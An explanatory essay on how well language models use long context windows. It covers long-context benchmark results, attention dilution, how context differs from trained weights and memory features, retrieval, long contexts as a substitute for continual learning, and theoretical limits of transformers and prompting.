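State tracking got worse for all five models. In pattern learning, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better at 64,000 tokens than at 8,000 and then declined, so the extra evidence seems to have helped them up to a point. The other three never gained much from it. With only 50 samples per task, the small differences in the table may be noise.

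At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better at tracking cups, coins and an order book (a list of open offers to buy and sell) than a simple guess that ignores the updates. This sounds worse than it is, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and gave the reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens to reason in. One Qwen model used up its whole allowance writing out the swaps one by one. An agent that can run programs would solve the cup game with a few lines of Python, but this works only when the rules are clear enough to program, and a long email negotiation has no such rules. A larger allowance doesn't seem to help much. When they gave several open-weight models up to 32,000 tokens, on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000, scores levelled off after 16,000.

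Lookup scores mostly hold steady as the context grows, but there are exceptions here too. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 98 percent at 64,000 tokens but 38 percent at 128,000, the top of its published range. The original Qwen3 8B scored zero at 128,000, probably because the prompt and answer together exceeded its native window.

Answering questions about documents is closer to what companies use these models for. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, 26 of them at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. He used a program to generate documents from templates and a database of invented facts, so he knew the right answer to every question and no model could have seen the documents in training. The median loss in accuracy from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost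 28.3. Only the tiny Llama 3.2 1B improved, and it got most answers wrong at both lengths.

Some of Roig's questions asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. At the setting that gave each model its best overall accuracy, 19 of the 26 models invented answers more often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. He tested 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and all invented answers at least 10 percent of the time, even at their most favourable settings. GLM 4.6 invented answers 7 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens, 14 percent at 128,000 and about 70 percent at 200,000, so trying it only up to 128,000 tokens would have given a user little warning of the later increase.

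Roig's figures leave out the leading commercial models, and they mix the effect of a longer context with the effect of a harder task. A question that asks for a total over all documents gets harder as documents are added, even for a model that handles long contexts well. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93 to 61 percent on such questions but only from 93 to 82 percent on questions about a single document, so length alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

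*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including commercial ones, at lengths of up to a million tokens. It plotted each model's score against length and used the area under the curve as the overall score, so that a collapse at longer lengths would show. When the range was extended from 128,000 tokens to a million, the overall score fell by an average of 24.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5 percent, the least of any model. Scores fell most on retrieval and document questions, and less on questions about code.

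GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth place to eighth over that range. Its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning a task from examples in the prompt stayed at 98. Part of the drop comes from how the test handled long prompts. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any prompt that was too long for a model. A model can't find a needle that has been cut, but it can still learn from the many examples that remain. About three quarters of the area under the curve comes from lengths above 256,000 tokens, so a smaller window greatly lowers a model's score. That is fair for someone choosing a model, but the score understates how well GPT-5.2 uses the text it does receive.

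### MRCR at a million tokens

AI labs often quote MRCR scores when they announce a model with a long context window. When Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a score of 76 percent at a million tokens on the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, compared with 18.5 percent for its earlier Sonnet 4.5. Both models accept a million tokens, but by this test Sonnet 4.5 could make very little use of them.

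Scores haven't risen steadily with later models. An article that SoylentNews reposted around the launch of Subquadratic's SubQ gives 74.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, but doesn't state the length of the test. If the Claude figure is also for a million tokens, Opus 4.7 scored less than half what its predecessor did.

Published figures for the same model can also differ widely. *The million token models*, a 2026 blog post, reports 78.3 percent for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, slightly above the 76 percent in Anthropic's announcement. Different limits on reasoning could easily produce a gap of that size. The post reports 26.3 percent for Gemini, apparently version 3.1 Pro, but Huang and colleagues report 85.0 and 49.7 for the same model's retrieval, also with eight needles.

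These three Gemini scores are compatible because they cover different context lengths. The 85.0 is an average over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the 49.7 is an average from 8,000 to a million, and the 26.3 is the score at a million alone. The two averages imply a mean of about 45 between 128,000 and a million, which is consistent with scores falling from the eighties to the twenties as the context grows.

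Other choices also change the result. Yen and colleagues used four needles, which makes the task easier than eight. OpenAI's version gives partial credit for a nearly correct copy, whereas Huang and colleagues counted only exact copies. Token counts also vary between models, and a text of 512,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 came to more than 600,000 for many of the commercial models. Two models can be compared safely only if the same people ran both under the same settings.

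There are few independent results for models with windows of ten million tokens or more. In Roig's tests, the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout fell from 68 percent at 32,000 tokens to 46 percent at 200,000, a fiftieth of the window Meta claims for it. *The million token models* mentions independent tests in which Scout's recall got worse beyond a million tokens, but gives no figures. The published results for SubQ and Fern are the companies' own. Subquadratic reports that SubQ found the needle 92.1 percent of the time at 12 million tokens and scored 83 on MRCR v2. Mirendil has published less. At the launch of Fern 0.1 in October, it said it had used RULER for a basic check of the long context and would release full results later (杨, 2026, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*). Mirendil says Fern can hold nearly half a million lines of code. RULER mostly tests whether a model can find and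 trace planted items, so a good score would not show that Fern can follow how those lines depend on one another.

### Position and distraction

In 2023 the usual explanation for these failures was the position of the relevant information in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question with 20 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo got about 76 percent right when the passage came first, 54 percent when it was in the middle and 63 percent when it came last. With no passages, it got 56 percent right from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle. The prompt was only about 4,000 tokens long.

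The effect is weaker in later models, at least for simple lookup. Chroma placed its needle at 11 depths in prompts for 18 models and found no notable difference between depths. *The million token models* repeats the claim that models neglect the middle, but gives no test results for it. Position did matter when Chroma had models copy a long run of the word "apple" that contained a single "apples". They placed the odd word correctly more often when it came near the beginning. The effect also can't explain why lookup gets worse with length at every depth.

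There is better evidence for distracting material as a cause. Chroma paired the needle about the classmate's tip with a similar sentence, in which a college professor recommends writing every day. One such distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude models more often replied that they couldn't find an answer. Needles less similar in meaning to the question also became harder to find as the text grew, although the better models found them easily in short prompts.

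However, the effect of the surrounding text is hard to predict. All 18 models did better on average when Chroma shuffled the essays' sentences into random order, though an odd sentence might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma offers no mechanism for this or its other results.

A longer context can make relevant text harder for a model to use, partly because attention shares add up to one. Each token's share is proportional to e raised to the power of its matching score. If one relevant token scores 10 points higher than every other token, its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,026, against 1 for each of the rest. Among 1,000 tokens it gets 22,026/(22,026 + 999), or 96 percent of the attention. Among 128,000 tokens it gets 15 percent, and among a million about 2 percent. To keep 96 percent at a million tokens, it would need to score about 7 points higher still. A model can learn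 to score relevant text that sharply, but similar, irrelevant text makes this harder because it also scores highly.

This dilution should lower accuracy more when an answer requires two facts, since it can affect each of them. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested this on a small scale, giving two GPT-4.1 models 200 questions about a single passage and 200 that require combining facts. They kept a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and put unrelated text in front of it until the prompt reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5 to 57.0 percent on the single-passage questions and from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on those that require combining facts. The relevant passage always came right before the question, so its depth in the text can't explain either drop.

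Dhara and Sheth also gave the simplest possible model of dilution, in which relevant text gets attention in proportion to its length. In a 2,048-token context, a 256-token passage would get an eighth of the attention, and a question that needs two successful steps would succeed (1/8)² = 1/64 as often as before. Accuracy on the combined questions was still about half of what it had been, so GPT-4.1 picks out relevant text far better than this model assumes. The model does correctly predict that questions that combine facts lose more accuracy.

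### Training and length itself

Another possible cause is that few training texts are as long as models' advertised context windows. That would explain why performance can drop suddenly near a model's maximum context length, as it does for Llama 3.1 70B at 128,000 tokens. If so, more training on long texts should help.

Results from Yen and colleagues suggest that training on long texts can improve lookup without improving state tracking. Princeton researchers made ProLong 8B by further training the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 8B on long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the version without Princeton's own final round of instruction tuning scored 95 percent on lookup, while the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 percent. Their state-tracking scores were nearly the same (−0.43 and −0.45 on the scale of the earlier table), and both were about as good as the simple guess. This is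 weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways too.

The last possible cause is the length of the input itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Yufeng Du and colleagues (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming, focusing on cases in which the model could retrieve all the relevant text perfectly. Performance still fell by between 13.9 and 85 percent as the input grew, even though it stayed well within the models' claimed context windows. A drop remained when the added material was only blank space, so near misses were not the cause. Moving the evidence to just before the question gave a similar drop, so its depth in the text was not the cause either.

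Du and colleagues then masked the added tokens, so that the model could attend only to the relevant ones. Masked tokens get no share of attention, so by the arithmetic above the loss should have disappeared. Some loss remained, so dilution explains at most part of it. Masking does leave a gap in the position numbers where the filler used to be, and the model may handle text on either side of a large gap less well because it rarely met such distances in training. In that case the effect of length would partly be an effect of training, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and training.

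Du and colleagues propose a remedy that works whichever is true. The model first writes out the evidence it has found and then solves the problem, so the facts it needs are close together at the end of the context. This raised GPT-4o's scores on RULER by up to 4 percent.

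## How context differs from training knowledge and persistent memory

A model can get information from a long prompt, from its weights, or from a store outside the model, such as a file or a database. In the last case, a program copies text from the store into the context.

### One fact in three places

Suppose a town library has changed its Thursday closing time from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m., and someone asks a chat assistant when the library closes.

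If the training text included the library's old web page, the model may answer 6. It may also have no reliable answer, because a model usually needs many mentions of a fact to learn it, and few documents mention a small library. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of quiz questions. They found that the accuracy of BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3, rose from about 25 percent on questions with ten relevant documents to more than 55 percent on questions with ten thousand. The new hours can enter the weights only if the developer trains the model further or releases a successor, and even then one notice on the library's website might not be enough for the model to learn them.

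The user can get around this by pasting the notice, which is perhaps 20 tokens long, into the chat. The model can then answer 8 straight away, and can keep doing so as long as the chat program resends the notice with each message. A new chat doesn't include the notice, so the model may answer 6 again.

An assistant with a memory feature might save the line "The user's library closes at 8 on Thursdays". When the user asks about the library's hours again a month later, the program puts that line into the context, where the model reads it. A saved line can go out of date, too. If the library returns to its old hours, the assistant will probably keep answering 8 until someone corrects the line.

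| | Weights | Context | Outside store |
|---|---|---|---|
| How information gets in | The developer trains the model on it, usually with many mentions | A person or program includes it in the request, or the model writes it | A user, a program or the model (through a tool) saves it |
| How long it lasts | As long as that version of the model is in use | As long as each new request includes it | Until someone deletes it |
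| How much fits | Hundreds of gigabytes in GPT-3, though much less in usable facts | About 2 megabytes of text in a million tokens | As much as the disks can hold |
| Who can read or edit it | Whoever has the weights can change them, but nobody can read them like a text | Whoever builds the request | Anyone with access to the store |
| What removes it | Further training can overwrite it | The conversation ends, or the harness cuts or summarises the text | Someone deletes it, or a search fails to find it |

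The difference is clearest when a fact needs correcting. Correcting the library's hours in a memory store means changing one character, but no single number in the model's weights holds the closing time. Kevin Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that a calculated change to one layer of a GPT model could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But when Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several such editing methods in 2023, the models often failed to update other facts that followed from the edited one. For example, a model with a corrected closing time might still advise a reader not to go at 7, when the library is open.

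### How much a prompt can carry

GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 different tokens. Choosing one of them takes log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, so a full prompt of 2,048 tokens carries at most

2,048 × 15.6 ≈ 32,000 bits ≈ 4 kilobytes

GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, nearly 90 million times as much as its prompt can carry. OpenAI trained them on about 300 billion tokens, which by the same measure could carry up to 590 gigabytes. A model with a window of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive about 16.6 bits per token, or 2 megabytes in all. That is about 500 times as much as GPT-3's prompt can carry, but less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of its weights.

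Real prompts contain less information than this limit, which assumes that every token is equally likely at every point, as in gibberish. In ordinary English, a model can predict much of what comes next. Assuming each token adds 3 bits that the model couldn't have predicted, a full GPT-3 prompt would contain less than 800 bytes of new information, and a million tokens would contain about 375 kilobytes.

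The weights also hold fewer facts than their size suggests. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies and measured about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared a hundred times. If 2 bits also held for GPT-3, its 175 billion weights could store about 44 gigabytes of facts, roughly 11 million times the content of its prompt. GPT-3 is far larger than the models they tested, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, the weights could still store about a million times as much as the prompt.

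A short prompt can draw on what the model learned in training because it only has to select what the model should use. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, two tokens can distinguish about 2.5 billion cases. The instruction "Translate into French" contains no French grammar, but it changes the calculation so that what the weights hold about French affects the next token. In GPT-3, all 175 billion weights take part in processing each token. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights per token. The model selects which ones to use as it processes the text.

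A full GPT-3 prompt of 4 kilobytes turns into a key-value cache of 9.7 gigabytes, which shows how much the weights add. But the software calculates the cache from the prompt and the weights alone, so the cache can't contain more information about the user's situation than the prompt did. A well-chosen question may bring out everything the model learned about libraries, but for the same reason it can't bring out opening hours that are in neither the prompt nor the weights.

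### When context and weights disagree

A model that learned the old hours in training and then reads the new notice in its context has two conflicting answers available. Nothing in the design of attention gives the context priority. Both sources affect the next-token probabilities, and their relative influence depends on the model's training and how the prompt presents the information.

Researchers test whether models rely on context or training knowledge by altering passages. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a text with a different name and found that question-answering models often gave the original answer anyway, because they had memorised it. Later models follow the context more readily. In 2023, Jian Xie and colleagues found that a single coherent passage could usually make a model change its earlier answer. When given passages supporting both answers, however,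 the models tended to favour the one that agreed with what they had learned in training.

In *ClashEval*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou (2024) gave six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a passage in which the answer was right, slightly wrong or absurd. The models often replaced their own correct answer with a false one from the passage. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when they had less confidence in their original answer. A model would therefore probably accept a notice that the library closes at 8, but be less likely to accept one that gives the closing time as 4 in the morning.

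This is a sensible way to weigh evidence, but it lets small errors through. A passage that raises a drug dose by a fifth is more likely to mislead a model than one that multiplies it by a hundred, and a human reader is also less likely to notice it. A model may also wrongly reject a document that is correct but surprising, such as a new regulation that reverses an old one. All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are a better guide to the direction of these effects in current models than to their magnitude.

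### How much a model can learn from context alone

In-context learning can be as simple as reading a new closing time, but it can also mean picking up a whole skill from the prompt, with no change to the weights. A well-known test uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, so a model can't have learned much of it in training.

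*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models translate between English and Kalamang when given material from a grammar several hundred pages long, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The benchmark scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters match a reference translation. The best models reached 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. Tanzer, who had studied the same material, scored 51.6 and 57.0 respectively.

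Gemini 1.5, which Google announced in 2024, could fit all of the material, about 250,000 tokens, in its context window. Google reported that it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person who had learned from the same books, but worse than he did from Kalamang into English. The result seemed to show a model learning a language by reading a grammar, and it became a standard example of what a long context window makes possible.

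Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) doubted that the model had learned much from the grammar. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, they tested the book's translated example sentences and its explanations separately. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They also trained a small conventional translation model on translated sentences, and it did about as well as a large model with the whole book in its prompt. Grammatical information did help with judging whether a sentence was grammatical and with labelling the parts of words. But a few thousand well-chosen example sentences in the prompt would probably have helped translation more than a longer grammar.

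Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, have since built a broader test called *CL-bench*. Experts wrote its 500 contexts, which contain knowledge that models are very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the law of an invented country, an altered scientific definition or the manual for a new product. Each context comes with several tasks, for a total of 1,899. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 17 items. Ten leading models from late 2025 solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. When Dou and colleagues removed the context from a sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 percent. *ContextGuard* (2026) cites this result as evidence that the test measures use of the context.

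One task involves a software manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and asks for a function to override the safety checks. The manual contains no such function. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use it, but the alternative it wrote left out the drone's number, the destination and the required call for airspace clearance. It met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

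The window's size had little to do with these failures. The contexts average about 10,400 tokens, less than a tenth of what any of the ten models accepts. Solving rates did fall as the contexts got longer, by more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between the shortest and the longest. Dou and colleagues found that every model had ignored something in the context in more than half of its failed answers, and had misapplied something in at least 60 percent of them. The models did worst on tasks that require working out a law from data, with an average solving rate of 11.8 percent.

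The low scores partly reflect the strict marking. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted individual checklist items as well as whole tasks. GPT-5.1 met 76 percent of the items but solved 22.6 percent of the tasks. It missed exactly one item in 281 tasks, and meeting those items would have raised the share of tasks solved to about 37 percent. Three quarters of these misses concerned local rules about how to answer, such as a required label, an order of steps or a check for a special case.

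GPT-5.1 could usually find these rules when told to look for them. Zhong and colleagues had it list everything the context required of an answer, and its lists covered 94 percent of the relevant checklist items, which it hadn't seen. They then had it write an answer, check the draft against its list and fix any faults. This raised its score to 28.1 percent. The same procedure raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1 to 22.3 percent.

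Qi and colleagues used a similar method with four open-weight models, except that a program checked some of the rules. Kimi K2.5 improved from 15.4 to 21.4 percent, while the smallest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, gained only half a point. The procedure took almost three times as many tokens per task. On the tasks that require finding a pattern in data, all four models did worse with it than without. A list of rules is of little use when the context doesn't state the rule, and it may have drawn the models' attention away from the data. (With Zhong and colleagues' version, GPT-5.1 did slightly better on these tasks.)

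Scores also depend heavily on the model that marks the answers. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and found that two other judges agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time. In *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), with GPT-5.4 as the judge, every model scored below 7 percent, and GPT-5.4 solved only 3.7 percent. The paper attributes this mainly to formatting errors and possibly to a stricter judge. Because an answer must pass every item, scores are very sensitive to the judge's strictness. If a new judge randomly rejected one in ten of the items the old judge accepted, only 0.9¹⁷, or about 17 percent, of the successful answers with 17 items would still pass, and a score of 23.7 percent would fall to about 4 percent.

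Everyday material seems no easier. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same two institutions, has 405 tasks involving material such as group chats, scattered notes and exercise logs. In one task, the model must work out from a long chat when and where a book club finally agreed to meet, and who had organised it. GPT-5.4 scored highest of ten models, at 19.3 percent, and the average was 13.8 percent. Success was not strongly related to context length. In the group chats, models often confused who had said what.

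All these tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models, which may do considerably better. Still, the results suggest that fitting a document in a model's context window doesn't mean the model has learned it.

### Memory features and retrieval

Memory features in chat assistants add text to the context without changing the weights. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT can keep "saved memories", short notes such as a user's dietary preferences, and since April 2025 it can also draw on earlier chats. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, so a user who wants ChatGPT to forget something has to delete the saved memory as well. Depending on a user's settings, OpenAI may also use chats to train later models. A remark can then affect the weights, but only months later and as one line among billions, and the model may not learn it.

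Anthropic's memory tool for developers, released in September 2025, leaves more of the work to the model. Claude can request to create, read, change or delete files in a memory folder, and the developer's software carries out each request and controls where the files are stored. At the start of a later task, Claude checks the folder and opens the files that seem relevant. An agent that learns on Monday that a test fails without a network connection could write this down and read it on Tuesday. If it doesn't write it down, or doesn't open the file, it will have to find out again.

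Retrieval works on the same principle with larger collections. A program first cuts the documents into chunks. A second, smaller model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. This model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the program embeds it, finds the chunks with the closest lists and puts their text into the prompt. OpenAI's file search documentation gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens, with each chunk overlapping the next by 400. At those settings, a million tokens of documents become about 2,500 chunks. If the program selects 20 of them, the language model receives at most 16,000 tokens, or 1.6 percent of the collection.

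The model's answer then depends on which text is selected. Anthropic's article *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a chunk stating that a company's revenue grew by 3 percent over the previous quarter. The chunk names neither the company nor the quarter, so a search for that company's results may miss it. Anthropic had a model add a short explanation to every chunk before indexing it. This reduced the share of relevant chunks missing from the top 20 results from 5.7 to 3.7 percent. Adding a keyword search and a second round of ranking reduced it to 1.9 percent. For collections under 200,000 tokens, Anthropic advised developers to skip retrieval and put everything into the prompt.

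Retrieval can also miss text that is needed but doesn't resemble the question. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events. A rule elsewhere in the 40,000-token context prescribes an exact warning label for any skipped event number. A search for passages about anomalies may well find the definition of an anomaly but miss this rule. Zhong and colleagues also tried twelve existing methods on CL-bench, about half of them based on retrieving or reorganising the context, and none beat a plain full prompt by more than one point.

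Chroma's results for chat histories seem to contradict this, since models did much better with only the relevant 300 tokens. But Chroma supplied exactly the right passages, which a real search can't always do. Raschka suggests retrieval when a small part of the material contains the evidence, and a long prompt when filtering would break important connections, as with definitions spread across a contract. In the library example, a single saved line is enough, so retrieval works well. A lawyer checking whether two clauses of a 300-page contract conflict would do better to include the whole contract in the prompt.

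### Whether long contexts could replace learning on the job

A person in a new job improves over months, but a model with fixed weights begins every task with the same abilities, apart from what someone puts into its context. Many researchers consider the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after release, one of the main limits on current systems. One proposed solution is to keep the model's entire work history in a very long context without changing the weights.

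Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how long such a context would have to be. It assumed a screen recording at two images per second and 250 tokens per image, or 500 tokens per second. At that rate, a million tokens would cover about half an hour, and ten million would cover about six hours, less than a full working day. Ten billion would cover about eight months of uninterrupted recording, or nearly 700 eight-hour working days.

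Text takes far less room. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads perhaps 30,000 tokens a day at work. Six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, 125 words per minute, adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. The total is roughly 100,000 tokens a day and 35 million a year, so a million-token window would hold ten days' worth. The estimate leaves out what a worker learns by watching and trying things without putting them into words, which may be a large part of learning a job.

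Epoch AI considered long contexts a promising route partly because windows had been growing thirtyfold per year, but the leading models have since stayed at about a million tokens. Hardware is one obstacle to longer windows. If a model's cache used 70 kilobytes per token, as DeepSeek V3's compact cache does, a year of text for a single digital employee would take up about 2.5 terabytes, the memory of four servers with eight H100 processors each. Ten billion tokens would need more than a thousand such servers. According to Epoch AI, Google held back the 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost.

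Each request would also be expensive. OpenAI charges about $2 per million tokens for reused text in long prompts to GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, each step by a model with a year of experience in its context would cost about $70, even if the new instruction were one line long. If the model had learned the same things in its weights, using them would add nothing to the price.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, objects that written experience can't replace practice. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who could not learn to play from them alone, however good they were. Epoch AI accepts that summaries lose much of what matters, but argues that a much longer context would need less summarising. The model could also use idle time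 to reorganise what it had recorded, and the software could store experience as specially trained keys and values instead of text.

CL-bench gives a different reason for doubt. Models that overlook a rule in 10,000 tokens of clear documentation are unlikely to learn a profession from 35 million tokens of notes and messages. More training in the use of long contexts may fix this, as Epoch AI expects, and simple lookup improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026. But that improvement would come from better use of the context, and a larger window alone would add little.

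Dou and colleagues point out that updating the weights through further training is expensive and can damage what a model already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It is also an unreliable way to teach a model a single fact. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned new facts slowly in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and became more prone to invent answers once they had learned them. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models then couldn't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Models have no trouble answering this kind of question when the statement is in the prompt.

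Facts, then, are better kept in context, at least while they fit. The argument for training the weights is stronger for skills that take thousands of examples to learn. The company wouldn't have to store a full copy of the model for each customer. LoRA, a method that Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest fixed. For GPT-3, it reduced the data saved for each customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

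Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues (2025) let a model continue training on its prompt while reading it, which stores part of the content in the weights. The time per new token then stays constant however long the text is. At 128,000 tokens, their 3-billion-weight model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention and predicted text about equally well, but it was much worse at finding an exact detail planted in the text.

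There is little direct comparison on realistic work so far. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve over six sequences of related tasks, 301 tasks in total. Two systems labelled ICL, for in-context learning, lead the ranking of twelve. They use Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an average reward of 0.196, and GPT-5.4, with 0.189. Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, is third with 0.185. The differences are small. The order may indicate how best to present past experience to a model, but all three systems use commercial models with fixed weights, so it does not show whether a model that changed its weights would have learned more from the same tasks.

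## What a fixed-length prompt can accomplish

The length of a prompt limits how much a model can read at once. What the model can do with that text also depends on how many tokens it may write before it answers, and on whether the software around it stores text outside the window.

### One pass through the network

A model passes its context through its layers once to produce each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a calculation in which each step depends on the last has to fit into 96 rounds of attention and arithmetic. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

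This matters for tasks like the game with cups and balls, where the obvious method takes one step per swap. GPT-3 and nearly all later language models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that in one pass a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. A shallow circuit is a network of logic gates in which a signal passes through the same small number of gates however long the input is. Most theorists believe that no shallow circuit can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass either.

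The result concerns lists of every length, so it doesn't rule out success at a particular length. A network can save depth by combining swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. A list of 107 swaps takes 7 rounds of pairing. A million-token prompt, at 12 tokens per swap, holds about 83,000 swaps and takes 17 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that depth growing this slowly is enough for a large class of similar tasks. GPT-3 therefore has enough layers in principle, but training may not find weights that use them this way.

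Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit, which is one reason reasoning tokens help. If the model writes that the ball is now under cup 3, those tokens enter the context and the next pass can start from them. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can chain 96,000 layers of calculation, though the result of one pass reaches the bottom layer of the next only as a written token. In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal found that a handful of written steps adds little. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input, the model can follow the cups through a list of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way.

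### What a prompt can make a model do

A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can influence the model's calculation only through the sums computed in the attention layers. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out what this allows for ordinary prompts and two more powerful variants, soft prompts and prefixes. A soft prompt consists of lists of numbers, found by training, that need not correspond to words. A prefix inserts such numbers into every layer.

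Suppose a token divides its attention between two other tokens in the user's text, 80 percent to one and 20 percent to the other. A prefix now takes half of the attention. The two tokens get 40 and 10 percent, still a ratio of four to one, because the prefix doesn't alter their matching scores. If the prefix takes a share α of the attention, the layer's output is

(1 − α) × (output without the prefix) + α × (value supplied by the prefix)

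Within a layer, a prefix can weaken what the layer would have calculated and push the result in a fixed direction. It can't make a token attend to a different part of the user's text, although the push changes what the next layer receives, so attention patterns can shift in later layers. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, but can't teach it tasks that require new attention patterns. In one experiment, they used a tiny transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. No prefix they trained could make it sort in descending order, but training its weights further could.

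The same three researchers qualified this conclusion a year later in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), they showed that a transformer with one attention head and the right prefix can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, if its depth grows in proportion to the sequence's length. The construction in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs only eight layers and short prompts, but it replaces one of the network's standard components with a specially designed function.

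Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take a single untrained attention layer with random weights and construct a soft prompt for the function they want. Each prompt token stores an example input and its output. Given a new input, the layer averages the stored outputs, giving the most weight to those whose inputs are closest to the new one. The function is therefore in the prompt, and the network only looks it up. The number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of independent input dimensions. With ten stored values along each dimension, the table has 1,000 entries for three dimensions and a million for six.

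The universality results and the earlier limits are compatible. The proofs either choose weights that suit the purpose or put the whole function into the prompt as numbers that no text could express, and a user of a commercial model can do neither. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses coin tosses to show what goes wrong when a model has learned something other than the task the user wants. Suppose a model was trained on tosses of coins whose bias could be anything. After H heads in N tosses, its best estimate of the chance of another head is (H + 1)/(N + 2). A user now wants it to predict tosses of a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, with both equally likely.

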